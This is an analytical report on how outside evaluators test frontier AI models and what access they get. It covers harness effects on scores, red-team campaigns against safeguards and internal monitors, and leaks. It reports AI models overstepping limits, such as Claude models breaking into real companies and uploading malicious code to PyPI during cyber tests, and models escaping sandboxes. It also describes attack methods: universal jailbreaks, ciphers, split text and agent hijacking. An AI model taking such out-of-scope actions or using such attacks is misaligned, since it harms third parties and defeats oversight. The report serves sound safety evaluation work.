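The harnesses differ in what they retain between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes, while the Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 80 points higher with the Provider Adapter. Reasoning effort affected the score greatly with the standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator who reported only "Astra, low effort" would have left out the most important fact, which is the harness used.

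OpenAI had reported the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol about five weeks earlier, in late July. The benchmark's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect can be large.

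The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and now reports results from both harnesses. A red team that wants to know the most a model can do should use the better one, since attackers can too. If a team measured hacking skill with a harness that discarded the model's plan after every command, it could easily declare a dangerous model harmless.

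Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in which TNW admits making the same mistake. The article also reports that OpenAI changed Sol's published score on a hacking benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5% after Astra's launch. The higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy.

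### Reading a result with the classifiers off

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people then install. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

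This does not mean that Astra attacks strangers in three out of ten tasks. The 29.2% applies to one pre-release version, in scenarios that AISI designed, without a safeguard that ordinary users have. To estimate how often users would see the behaviour, someone would need to know how many real tasks resemble the scenarios and how many attacks get past the safeguards. Suppose one task in 1,000 is similar and the safeguards miss 10% of attacks. The rate would then be

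0.292 × 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00003

or about three attacks in 100,000 tasks. Over ten million tasks, that would still be nearly 300 attacks. I.e. a low rate is not automatically reassuring, and both of the assumed inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten.

AISI had sensible reasons for testing this way. Writing about a different cyber evaluation, AISI explained that it disables the classifiers to find out what a model can do, and acknowledged that the public doesn't get models without them. Results without classifiers are also relevant to people who use a model with fewer restrictions, such as lab staff and approved security researchers.

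Comparing Astra with Sol is probably more informative than looking at either model's rate alone, but the result differs between tests. OpenAI built its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. Astra therefore looks much better than Sol in OpenAI's test but much worse in AISI's. The tests use different scenarios, and the model versions or settings may differ too. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to explain how its alignment tests relate to the model's training, and added that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

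### How to check which model is answering

To compare versions, a tester first has to know which one is answering, usually from a version identifier. The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick were named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct", so anyone who recorded the full name could tell them apart. A product name is much less precise. For example, OpenAI has repeatedly updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT without renaming it.

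The best-known study of changes between model versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The first draft reported that accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. But the test contained only primes, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the model had mostly switched from calling every number prime to calling every number composite. Its behaviour had changed a great deal, but there was little evidence that either version could tell primes from composites.

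The reliability of identifiers also depends on the provider's honesty and competence. A tester can check them by statistically comparing the model's answers before and after release. Suppose a tester asks a model ten times during a campaign to name a fruit in one word, always with the same settings. It answers "apple" eight times and "mango" twice. After the release, the tester asks ten more times and gets "apple" twice and "mango" eight times.

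If the same model in the same configuration gave all 20 answers, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary. Any division of the answers into two groups of ten is then equally likely, and there are 184,756 such divisions. The tester counts those with a gap at least as large as the real one:

- Eight apples and two mangoes in the first group: 45 × 45 = 2,025 ways
- Nine apples and one mango: 10 × 10 = 100 ways
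- Ten apples: 1 way

That makes 2,126, and including equally large gaps in the other direction doubles it to 4,252. The probability of a gap at least this large by chance is 4,252 / 184,756, or about 2.3%. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the tester has fairly good evidence that something changed. If the counts had been seven and three, the probability would have been 18%, and the tester could not have concluded much.

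Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so researchers compare how similar they are. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measured whether answers within each set resembled one another more than they resembled answers from the other set, then judged the difference in much the same way. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

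The test has three limitations for red teams. It detects any change in the answers, so a new system prompt can look like a new model. It also needs many answers from each version to detect small changes. If the share of "apple" answers fell from 80% to 60%, the tester would need about 82 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Finally, it will usually miss a change that affects only rare prompts, where many dangerous failures occur.

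A test of whether two versions are exactly the same also becomes less useful as the sample grows, because almost any further training changes the answers slightly, and a large enough sample will reveal the difference. The tester then knows that the model has changed, but not whether it has become more dangerous.

A provider can make cheating harder to detect by sending only some requests to a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests using only a model's text output need many queries and fail to detect subtle substitutions. They favour secure hardware, in which the chip provides evidence of the software and weights it is running.

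Another approach is for the lab to publish a cryptographic commitment during the test. This is a short code computed from the weights that doesn't reveal them but prevents the lab from later passing off different weights as the originals. After release, the lab can attach a mathematical proof to an answer, showing that the committed weights produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

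These proofs take a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that its system needed up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. But testers don't need a proof for every answer. If a provider used another model for 10% of requests, testers who demanded proofs for 30 answers, chosen at random after the provider had sent them, would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one substitution.

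A proof about the weights doesn't cover the classifiers, system prompt or harness unless the lab commits to those as well. It also wouldn't have helped with Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had tested an earlier version, and readers lacked a second set of results for the released one.

### When to repeat a test

How many tests a lab repeats should depend on what changed, because repeating all of them after every change would be wasteful and might lead the lab to make fewer fixes. If the lab has trained the weights further, it should repeat its tests of refusals and deception, because even narrow training can affect both. It should also repeat capability tests in any area the new training might have improved. If it has only replaced a classifier, measurements from a helpful-only model without classifiers remain valid, but testers need to start their attacks on the complete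 system again. If it has added a tool or given the harness better memory, it needs new tests of what the model can do as an agent.

How much retesting the final model needs also depends on the earlier result. If the checkpoint failed badly, as the one Apollo tested did, or only just passed, the final model should get the same tests again, preferably from the same evaluator. If the checkpoint passed easily and little has changed, a smaller sample may be enough, as long as the lab decides before it sees the answers what result would trigger the full test.

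Readers can judge most of this for themselves if the report records exactly what the evaluator tested. A useful record for an imaginary test might look like this:

| Detail | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Full identifier; second release candidate; the lab trained it for four more days after this test |
| Dates | Tested 3–7 March; model released 20 March |
| System prompt | The consumer app's prompt of 1 March, reproduced in full |
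| Tools and harness | Web search and code execution; hidden reasoning retained between steps; old messages summarised |
| Reasoning effort and settings | High effort; temperature 1; at most 200 steps |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals on; input classifier on; output classifier off; account bans off |
| Differences from the product | Users have the output classifier and account bans |
| Retests | Refusal tests repeated on the released version; hacking tests not repeated |

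Most of these entries don't reveal anything about how the lab built the model. If the system prompt is sensitive, the lab could publish a commitment to it and show the text only to evaluators. The record also needs its own date and change log, because labs revise their reports. Anthropic corrected figures for one of the Claude Opus 4 tests more than three months after publishing the system card, so two people who quote different numbers from that document may both have copied them accurately.

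## Case reports: what testers were given and what they found

Few accounts of real campaigns contain all of these details. Some of the fullest appeared on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI, both government institutes, had attacked their systems. OpenAI described two separate campaigns, while Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) treats its work with the two institutes as a single campaign.

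| | OpenAI and AISI | OpenAI and CAISI | Anthropic and both institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Helpful-only models; safeguard prototypes; ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent, first in early form, then as released | Models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, from unprotected to fully protected |
| Safeguards | Some switched off selectively; account bans disabled | Those of the released product | Several early versions of the classifiers, then newer ones |
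| Information | Internal policy on biological misuse; details of safeguard design; the safety monitor's chain of thought | Some understanding of the architecture, from early access | Safeguard architecture; known vulnerabilities; detailed content rules; classifier scores |
| Time | May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week | July 2025 | About a year, with daily contact in critical phases |
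| Findings | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | Two vulnerabilities, which CAISI combined into a working attack | Universal jailbreaks and other ways past the classifiers |
| Response | Product fixes, enforcement fixes and more classifier training | Fixes within one business day | Patches, better detection and a restructured safeguard architecture |

### AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

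AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of forbidden requests rather than one. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI also built special configurations for later rounds, based on what AISI had already found.

OpenAI's safety monitor is a model that reasons before it flags something, and AISI could read that reasoning. This is a big advantage because the reasoning may show which part of an attack triggered the flag. Testers who see only that an answer has disappeared have to guess. AISI found a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitoring, some by hand and some with automated attacks, and OpenAI used the set to measure and improve the monitoring.

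AISI also found gaps in the product's configuration that allowed harmful content to enter or leave without triggering moderation. A team that tested only the classifier would have missed these gaps, even if it could see all the classifier's scores, because the content never reached the classifier. For finding this kind of flaw, access to the complete product matters more than confidential information about it.

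OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would have lacked AISI's advantages and found some of the failures much harder to discover. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end of the campaign. Finding a universal attack on the full system now took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. With account bans switched on, those flags would probably have stopped an ordinary attacker.

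Suppose an attacker needs 200 attempts to develop a jailbreak, and each attempt has an independent 3% chance of leading to a ban. The chance of finishing on one account is

0.97^200 ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500. But attackers can open more accounts, and someone who gets the finished jailbreak from somebody else may need only one attempt. Bans are therefore much better protection against people who develop attacks than against people who copy them.

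It isn't possible to work out how much faster AISI was because of its access, since OpenAI gives the number of reports from AISI but not the hours it spent. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns against its biological safeguards, but doesn't say in the same account how many flaws testers found.

### CAISI's two "useless" vulnerabilities

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is better evidence for the value of time and skill. The team found two vulnerabilities but at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, it combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent through malicious text that the agent reads during a task.

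The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. With slightly less time for testing, CAISI might have reported the two bugs as harmless.

OpenAI attributes the attack to CAISI's combined expertise in cybersecurity and machine learning, and says CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws. Since the attack worked on the released product, a similarly skilled team with an ordinary subscription might eventually have found it.

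### What Anthropic's testers knew about the classifiers

Anthropic makes the stronger claim that deeper access for government red-teamers "enables more sophisticated vulnerability discovery", and describes several ways this can happen.

Anthropic gave testers a series of increasingly protected models. Testers could develop an attack against a model with no safeguards, then adapt it as Anthropic added them. The helpful-only versions also helped testers score harmful output precisely. A jailbreak can get past a model's refusals and still produce a vague or damaged answer, which testers can recognize if they have seen a helpful-only version's answer.

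Classifier scores also show testers how close a failed attack came to working. Suppose a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.5, and two versions of an attack score 0.97 and 0.61. A black-box tester sees only that both failed, but a tester who can see the scores knows that the second came closer.

Some of the attacks the institutes found used hidden instructions or false claims to mislead the classifier. Others used ciphers, or broke harmful text into pieces that looked harmless. The institutes also built automated systems that improved a weak jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one. Scores would be very useful to such a system, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the institutes fed them in.

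One universal jailbreak exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the attack. Anthropic says some of the other jailbreaks were tailored to its specific defences, which suggests that the testers were using what they knew about the design. But it doesn't say which of the resources it provided led to which findings. The architecture details may have been essential, or the testers may have got most of their results from the scores.

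Anthropic believes its list of known vulnerabilities helped the testers focus on valuable areas. That is plausible, but the list may also have narrowed their search, as any briefing can.

### Attacking monitors that users never meet

Labs use AI agents for their own work and monitor them for misbehaviour. An outsider with an ordinary account cannot test this monitoring. METR's *Updates* page lists two campaigns against these internal systems. In the first, published in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In the second, published in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour and also found several new vulnerabilities.

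At 40 hours a week, the first campaign took about 120 hours of work and the second about 240. It is a little worrying that so few people found new flaws so quickly. Perhaps inside access made them very productive, or perhaps few skilled people had attacked the monitors before. If the second explanation is right, the labs' own staff might have found the same flaws in three weeks.

The contribution of the access is much clearer here than in the government campaigns, because the outsiders could not have run the test without it. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the outsiders got access at Anthropic because one of its employees started the collaboration.

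### Pre-release tests that depend on the lab's answers

METR's pre-release evaluations have a different weakness, because they depend partly on what the lab tells METR about training. For GPT-5, OpenAI provided such information in an assurance checklist.

The risk of a mistaken conclusion grows with the number of lab answers it depends on. If it depends on five, and each has an assumed, independent 98% chance of being accurate and complete, the chance that all five are right is 0.98^5, or about 90%. If the evaluator could confirm three of them by inspecting training records, only two would remain in doubt, and the chance would rise to about 96%. Verifying even some of a lab's claims therefore helps.

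Anthropic had accidentally left out a training dataset when it trained the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research tested. If Apollo had asked beforehand whether the safety training was complete, an Anthropic employee might have honestly but wrongly answered yes.

In June 2026, METR qualified its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol more heavily. It wanted assurance that further training would not teach models to evade OpenAI's monitoring. An ordinary pre-release evaluation could not provide this. More days of testing the model's answers would not have helped, because the missing evidence was in OpenAI's internal systems.

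METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, when it was six weeks into a much deeper study of Anthropic's internal data. A pre-release evaluation examines what one model can do, whereas in the study METR looked at how quickly Anthropic was improving its models in general, including unannounced ones.

### Checking the method for gpt-oss

In 2025, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss instead of repeating them. According to METR's page, its summary of the exercise is dated 23 October 2025 and covers both METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Such a summary shows how the lab responded to advice, which accounts of the government campaigns mostly leave out.

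This kind of review is good at catching tests that are too weak. If a lab uses too few examples when it trains a model to restore a dangerous skill, a reviewer can see the number in the records and ask for a longer run. It is worse at catching mistakes in execution. If a bug marks a quarter of the correct answers as wrong, the recorded scores will be too low, but they may look reasonable to a reviewer who never runs the model.

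OpenAI planned to publish the weights, so other researchers could eventually repeat the experiment and expose an error of this kind. With a closed model, they would need the lab's permission. But OpenAI still needed the right answer before release, because a lab can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Reading the lab's own case

METR has used a similar approach to review the reports in which Anthropic assesses its own risks. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and provided further evidence in writing and in conversation. To review a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that the public version omits. METR also used its own measurements of the model, so it didn't have to rely entirely on what Anthropic had written.

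Omissions are harder to judge when a lab leaves evidence out from the beginning. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But it relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR had seen some of this material in other collaborations. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the unpublished material out.

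METR (2026) nevertheless published its view in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. An evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill can therefore criticise the lab in public, although this criticism concerned the quality of an argument and METR could make it without revealing any secrets.

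### Eleven weeks of data from Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic's internal data ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research. If AI speeds up its own development, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than people expect.

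METR received an unusually wide range of information, though this was not a red-team exercise and there were no safeguards to switch on or off. Anthropic redacted the detailed list, but Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, data on the efficiency of training algorithms, figures for the computing power used in training, staff numbers, surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. It also interviewed about 15 key employees and met frequently with two researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI R&D.

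The data covered three models that Anthropic had finished training since July but not released. METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which were not Anthropic's internal names, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The summary of METR's access mentions scores and sample tasks for internal models, but not permission to run them. METR therefore mostly analysed Anthropic's measurements instead of making its own.

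Anthropic still excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews, and in a small number of cases it withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. But METR wrote that Anthropic had shared more than they first agreed, according to Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*.

These were the main conclusions:

| Question | METR's estimate | METR's confidence |
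|---|---|---|
| How fast are capabilities improving on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About 2 times as fast | Highly uncertain; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| Did faster growth in training compute cause the increase? | No | Confident |
| How much of the current acceleration comes from using AI? | A majority, perhaps 80% | Very uncertain |
| Will a major bottleneck slow progress in the next 12 months? | No good evidence of one | Not confident |

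The 80% figure comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which also compares two estimates of how much AI progress has sped up. Anthropic had already published an estimate, in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, that capabilities were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's equivalent estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

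This is one of the few cases with a numerical estimate of what access added. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the old estimate. But according to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the newer internal models rule this out.

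Internal data also kept METR from accepting a much larger figure, which could have badly misled an evaluator who had nothing else. In informal polls on Slack, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. For example, if AI does half of a project's work instantly but leaves the other half unchanged, the project only finishes twice as fast.

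METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A team with only four weeks might well have published a different answer. Another month of data could also have changed METR's final answer, which is a reason to be careful with it.

### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check the conclusion METR was least confident in.

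METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it considers ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its responsible scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he justified the redactions by saying that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still assessing the pros and cons. The company planned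 to publish its own analysis within weeks.

The second reason is serious, because publishing a training method that doubled a lab's rate of progress could be quite harmful. But both reasons favour removing the same passages, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have removed any given passage for safety alone. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It's not obvious which way this would have biased the redactions, since rapid progress may both attract investors and alarm regulators.

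Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the published argument is only the part it was allowed to make, and that a stronger case exists. He may be right, but METR described the hidden evidence more cautiously, writing that much of it had multiple plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Readers who saw the full report might become either more worried or less worried.

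A second evaluator could partly solve this by reading all 100 pages under the same confidentiality terms and saying publicly whether it agrees. Anthropic would not have to reveal its methods to competitors, and the public would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement. Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress demand the full report.

McCandlish also said that this project is separate from Anthropic's scheme for embedded evaluators and began well before it. Anthropic's redaction rights over the embedded METR team are narrower, according to CNA, so the heavy redaction in November doesn't show how Anthropic will treat that team's reports. But compute and training methods are commercially sensitive under either arrangement, so the team's first report will be a good test of how limited the redactions are.

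### Two versions of the August report

On the same day, METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it could compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

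The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine a figure like 1.4. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

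METR reached a different view from the one a public reader would get, largely by reading documents and without having to attack a model. It also had other internal data by then, so the private report alone might not have changed its mind. Still, the case is good evidence that evaluators should see the full version of any report they review, even when the lab has already published a long one.

### How far to trust an account both sides accept

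Labs wrote both accounts of the 2025 government campaigns, and neither account mentions a finding that the lab rejected. Both institutes depended on the labs' voluntary cooperation, so they had a reason to accept a favorable description. The accounts are good evidence that the campaigns found real flaws, because a lab has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. They are much less clear about how many flaws remained or how often similar campaigns found nothing.

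The *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR published in May 2026, is unusually open about these pressures. The four participating companies could not veto the report as a whole, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Any company could also have left the exercise silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then withdrew.

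METR also explains how its need for good relationships influenced its choices. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These decisions are understandable, and METR stands by its conclusions, but the omissions all made the companies look better. METR doesn't take payment from the labs, but they give it access and free use of their models, and it couldn't do this kind of work without them.

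Statements about redactions are useful if the evaluator can report that a lab removed important evidence. In May, METR wrote that, apart from what it noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In November, it wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Because METR has now published an unfavorable statement, readers have more reason to believe its reassuring one.

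Labs' choice of which campaigns to publicise can distort the evidence even if every account is accurate. Suppose labs give testers deeper access in 12 campaigns, and it leads to an important discovery in six of them. If the labs describe five of those six and one of the other campaigns, the public sees a success rate of 83% when the real rate is 50%, and deeper access looks more useful than it is. A lab might also keep quiet about a flaw that it couldn't fix, so the published cases would understate how serious the remaining flaws are.

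None of the campaigns had a comparison group, but a lab could get some of the benefit of one by delaying part of the information. In a campaign like AISI's, testers could spend the first eight weeks without the monitor's chain of thought and the next eight weeks with it, recording the date of every finding. Suppose they discover three flaws in the first half and nine in the second. If each flaw had been equally likely to turn up in either half, the chance of nine or more in the second would be

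(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 2^12 = 299 / 4,096 ≈ 7%

This would be suggestive, but a dozen findings are too few to settle the question, even if the rate triples. The testers would also have more experience by the second half, while the lab's fixes would have made new flaws harder to find. To separate these effects, the lab would need to give several teams the information, each at a different time.

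## Incidents and disputes: what wider access costs

Labs limit what they give testers partly because they fear accidents and leaks. By the end of 2026, enough accidents and leaks had occurred to compare those fears with actual events.

### Tests that broke into real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The tests involved an environment run by Irregular, which also tested Astra's hacking skills. In each test, the model had to break into a machine on a network and retrieve hidden information.

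Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models but left the models' safety training in place. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

In one test, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

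In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The code was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. Mythos 5 had noted early on that uploading the code would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

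In the remaining test, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular needed to know that the prompt would describe the network as sealed, and Anthropic needed to know that this was false. Either company could have discovered the connection by trying to load an outside website from a test machine. Irregular, which chose the fictional company's name, could also have checked whether a real company used it.

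The six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but the earliest incident dates from April. A letter published by the office of US Representative Casar points out that Anthropic did not begin its review until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It adds that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism seems fair.

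Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the attacks, so switching them off contributed. But a capability test needs a model without those safeguards, and these tests didn't need the internet. Fixing the network therefore makes more sense than withholding the model.

Keeping the tests in-house wouldn't remove the risk either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models had also taken advantage of misconfigured sandboxes (isolated computing environments) in the company's internal evaluations, though they didn't compromise any outside system. At OpenAI, models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

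Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August. It now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- use a hardened sandbox that by default connects only to the model's API, and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape from the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision
- check that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't
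- state in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope
- monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and end any run that goes out of scope.

Anthropic also wants prompts to contain instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

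A lab that withholds the chain of thought can make a test less safe, because testers can't apply the monitoring rule to thinking they can't see.

Some tests need internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have that access. For such tests of unreleased models, Anthropic now works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. If they can't, it seems right to withhold the model from that test.

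### Leaks through testers and vendors

In November 2024, some artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, published a tool that let anyone use their access. They were protesting against what they saw as unpaid work for OpenAI. The company suspended the testers' access within hours. This could end the leak because the tool had let people use the model without giving them its weights.

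Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had limited to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking skills. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. Anthropic reported revoking the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (Cal-CSIC, 2026), a California state security bulletin.

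Anthropic's August risk report describes what may be the same event. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights.

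The Next Web also reports a much larger gap, in which Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run for eleven months on the platforms where people converse with its models and rate their answers. Outside vendors had vetted the approximately 50,000 people who had this access. When Anthropic searched the conversations afterwards, it found 62 high-risk transcripts that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate red teaming. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

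The number of people with access can affect the risk of a leak more than how much access each person has. Suppose each person has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of leaking something in a year. The chance of at least one leak is 0.06% with six embedded evaluators, 39% with 5,000 employees of partner companies, and over 99% with 50,000 contractors. Evaluators may know more valuable secrets, so this isn't a full comparison of the risks. But if a lab gives thousands of contractors an unfiltered model, the risk of leaks is a weak reason to refuse it to a small red team.

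Evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents and believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either. In March, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the app silently disabled the login. An attacker asked an agent for its API key, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key worked only for public models because the researcher had no access to sensitive ones.

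In May, hackers systematically probed METR's public services, possibly seeking access to frontier models. Over the same period, METR accidentally left a tool for querying its database exposed. METR had also mistakenly stored some outputs from sensitive models in the database, and a bug in the tool could have revealed these and other unpublished data. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

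In March, the theft of one METR researcher's key didn't expose any lab's secrets because METR's internal barriers worked. By the time of the May attack, those barriers had already failed because someone had put sensitive outputs in the wrong database. METR was lucky that the attackers apparently missed them. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

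### Protecting what testers receive

METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted level, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model are allowed to know which lab made it, what it can do and when the evaluation takes place. They refer to the model by an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows its real name. Other METR staff can't prompt the model or read its answers.

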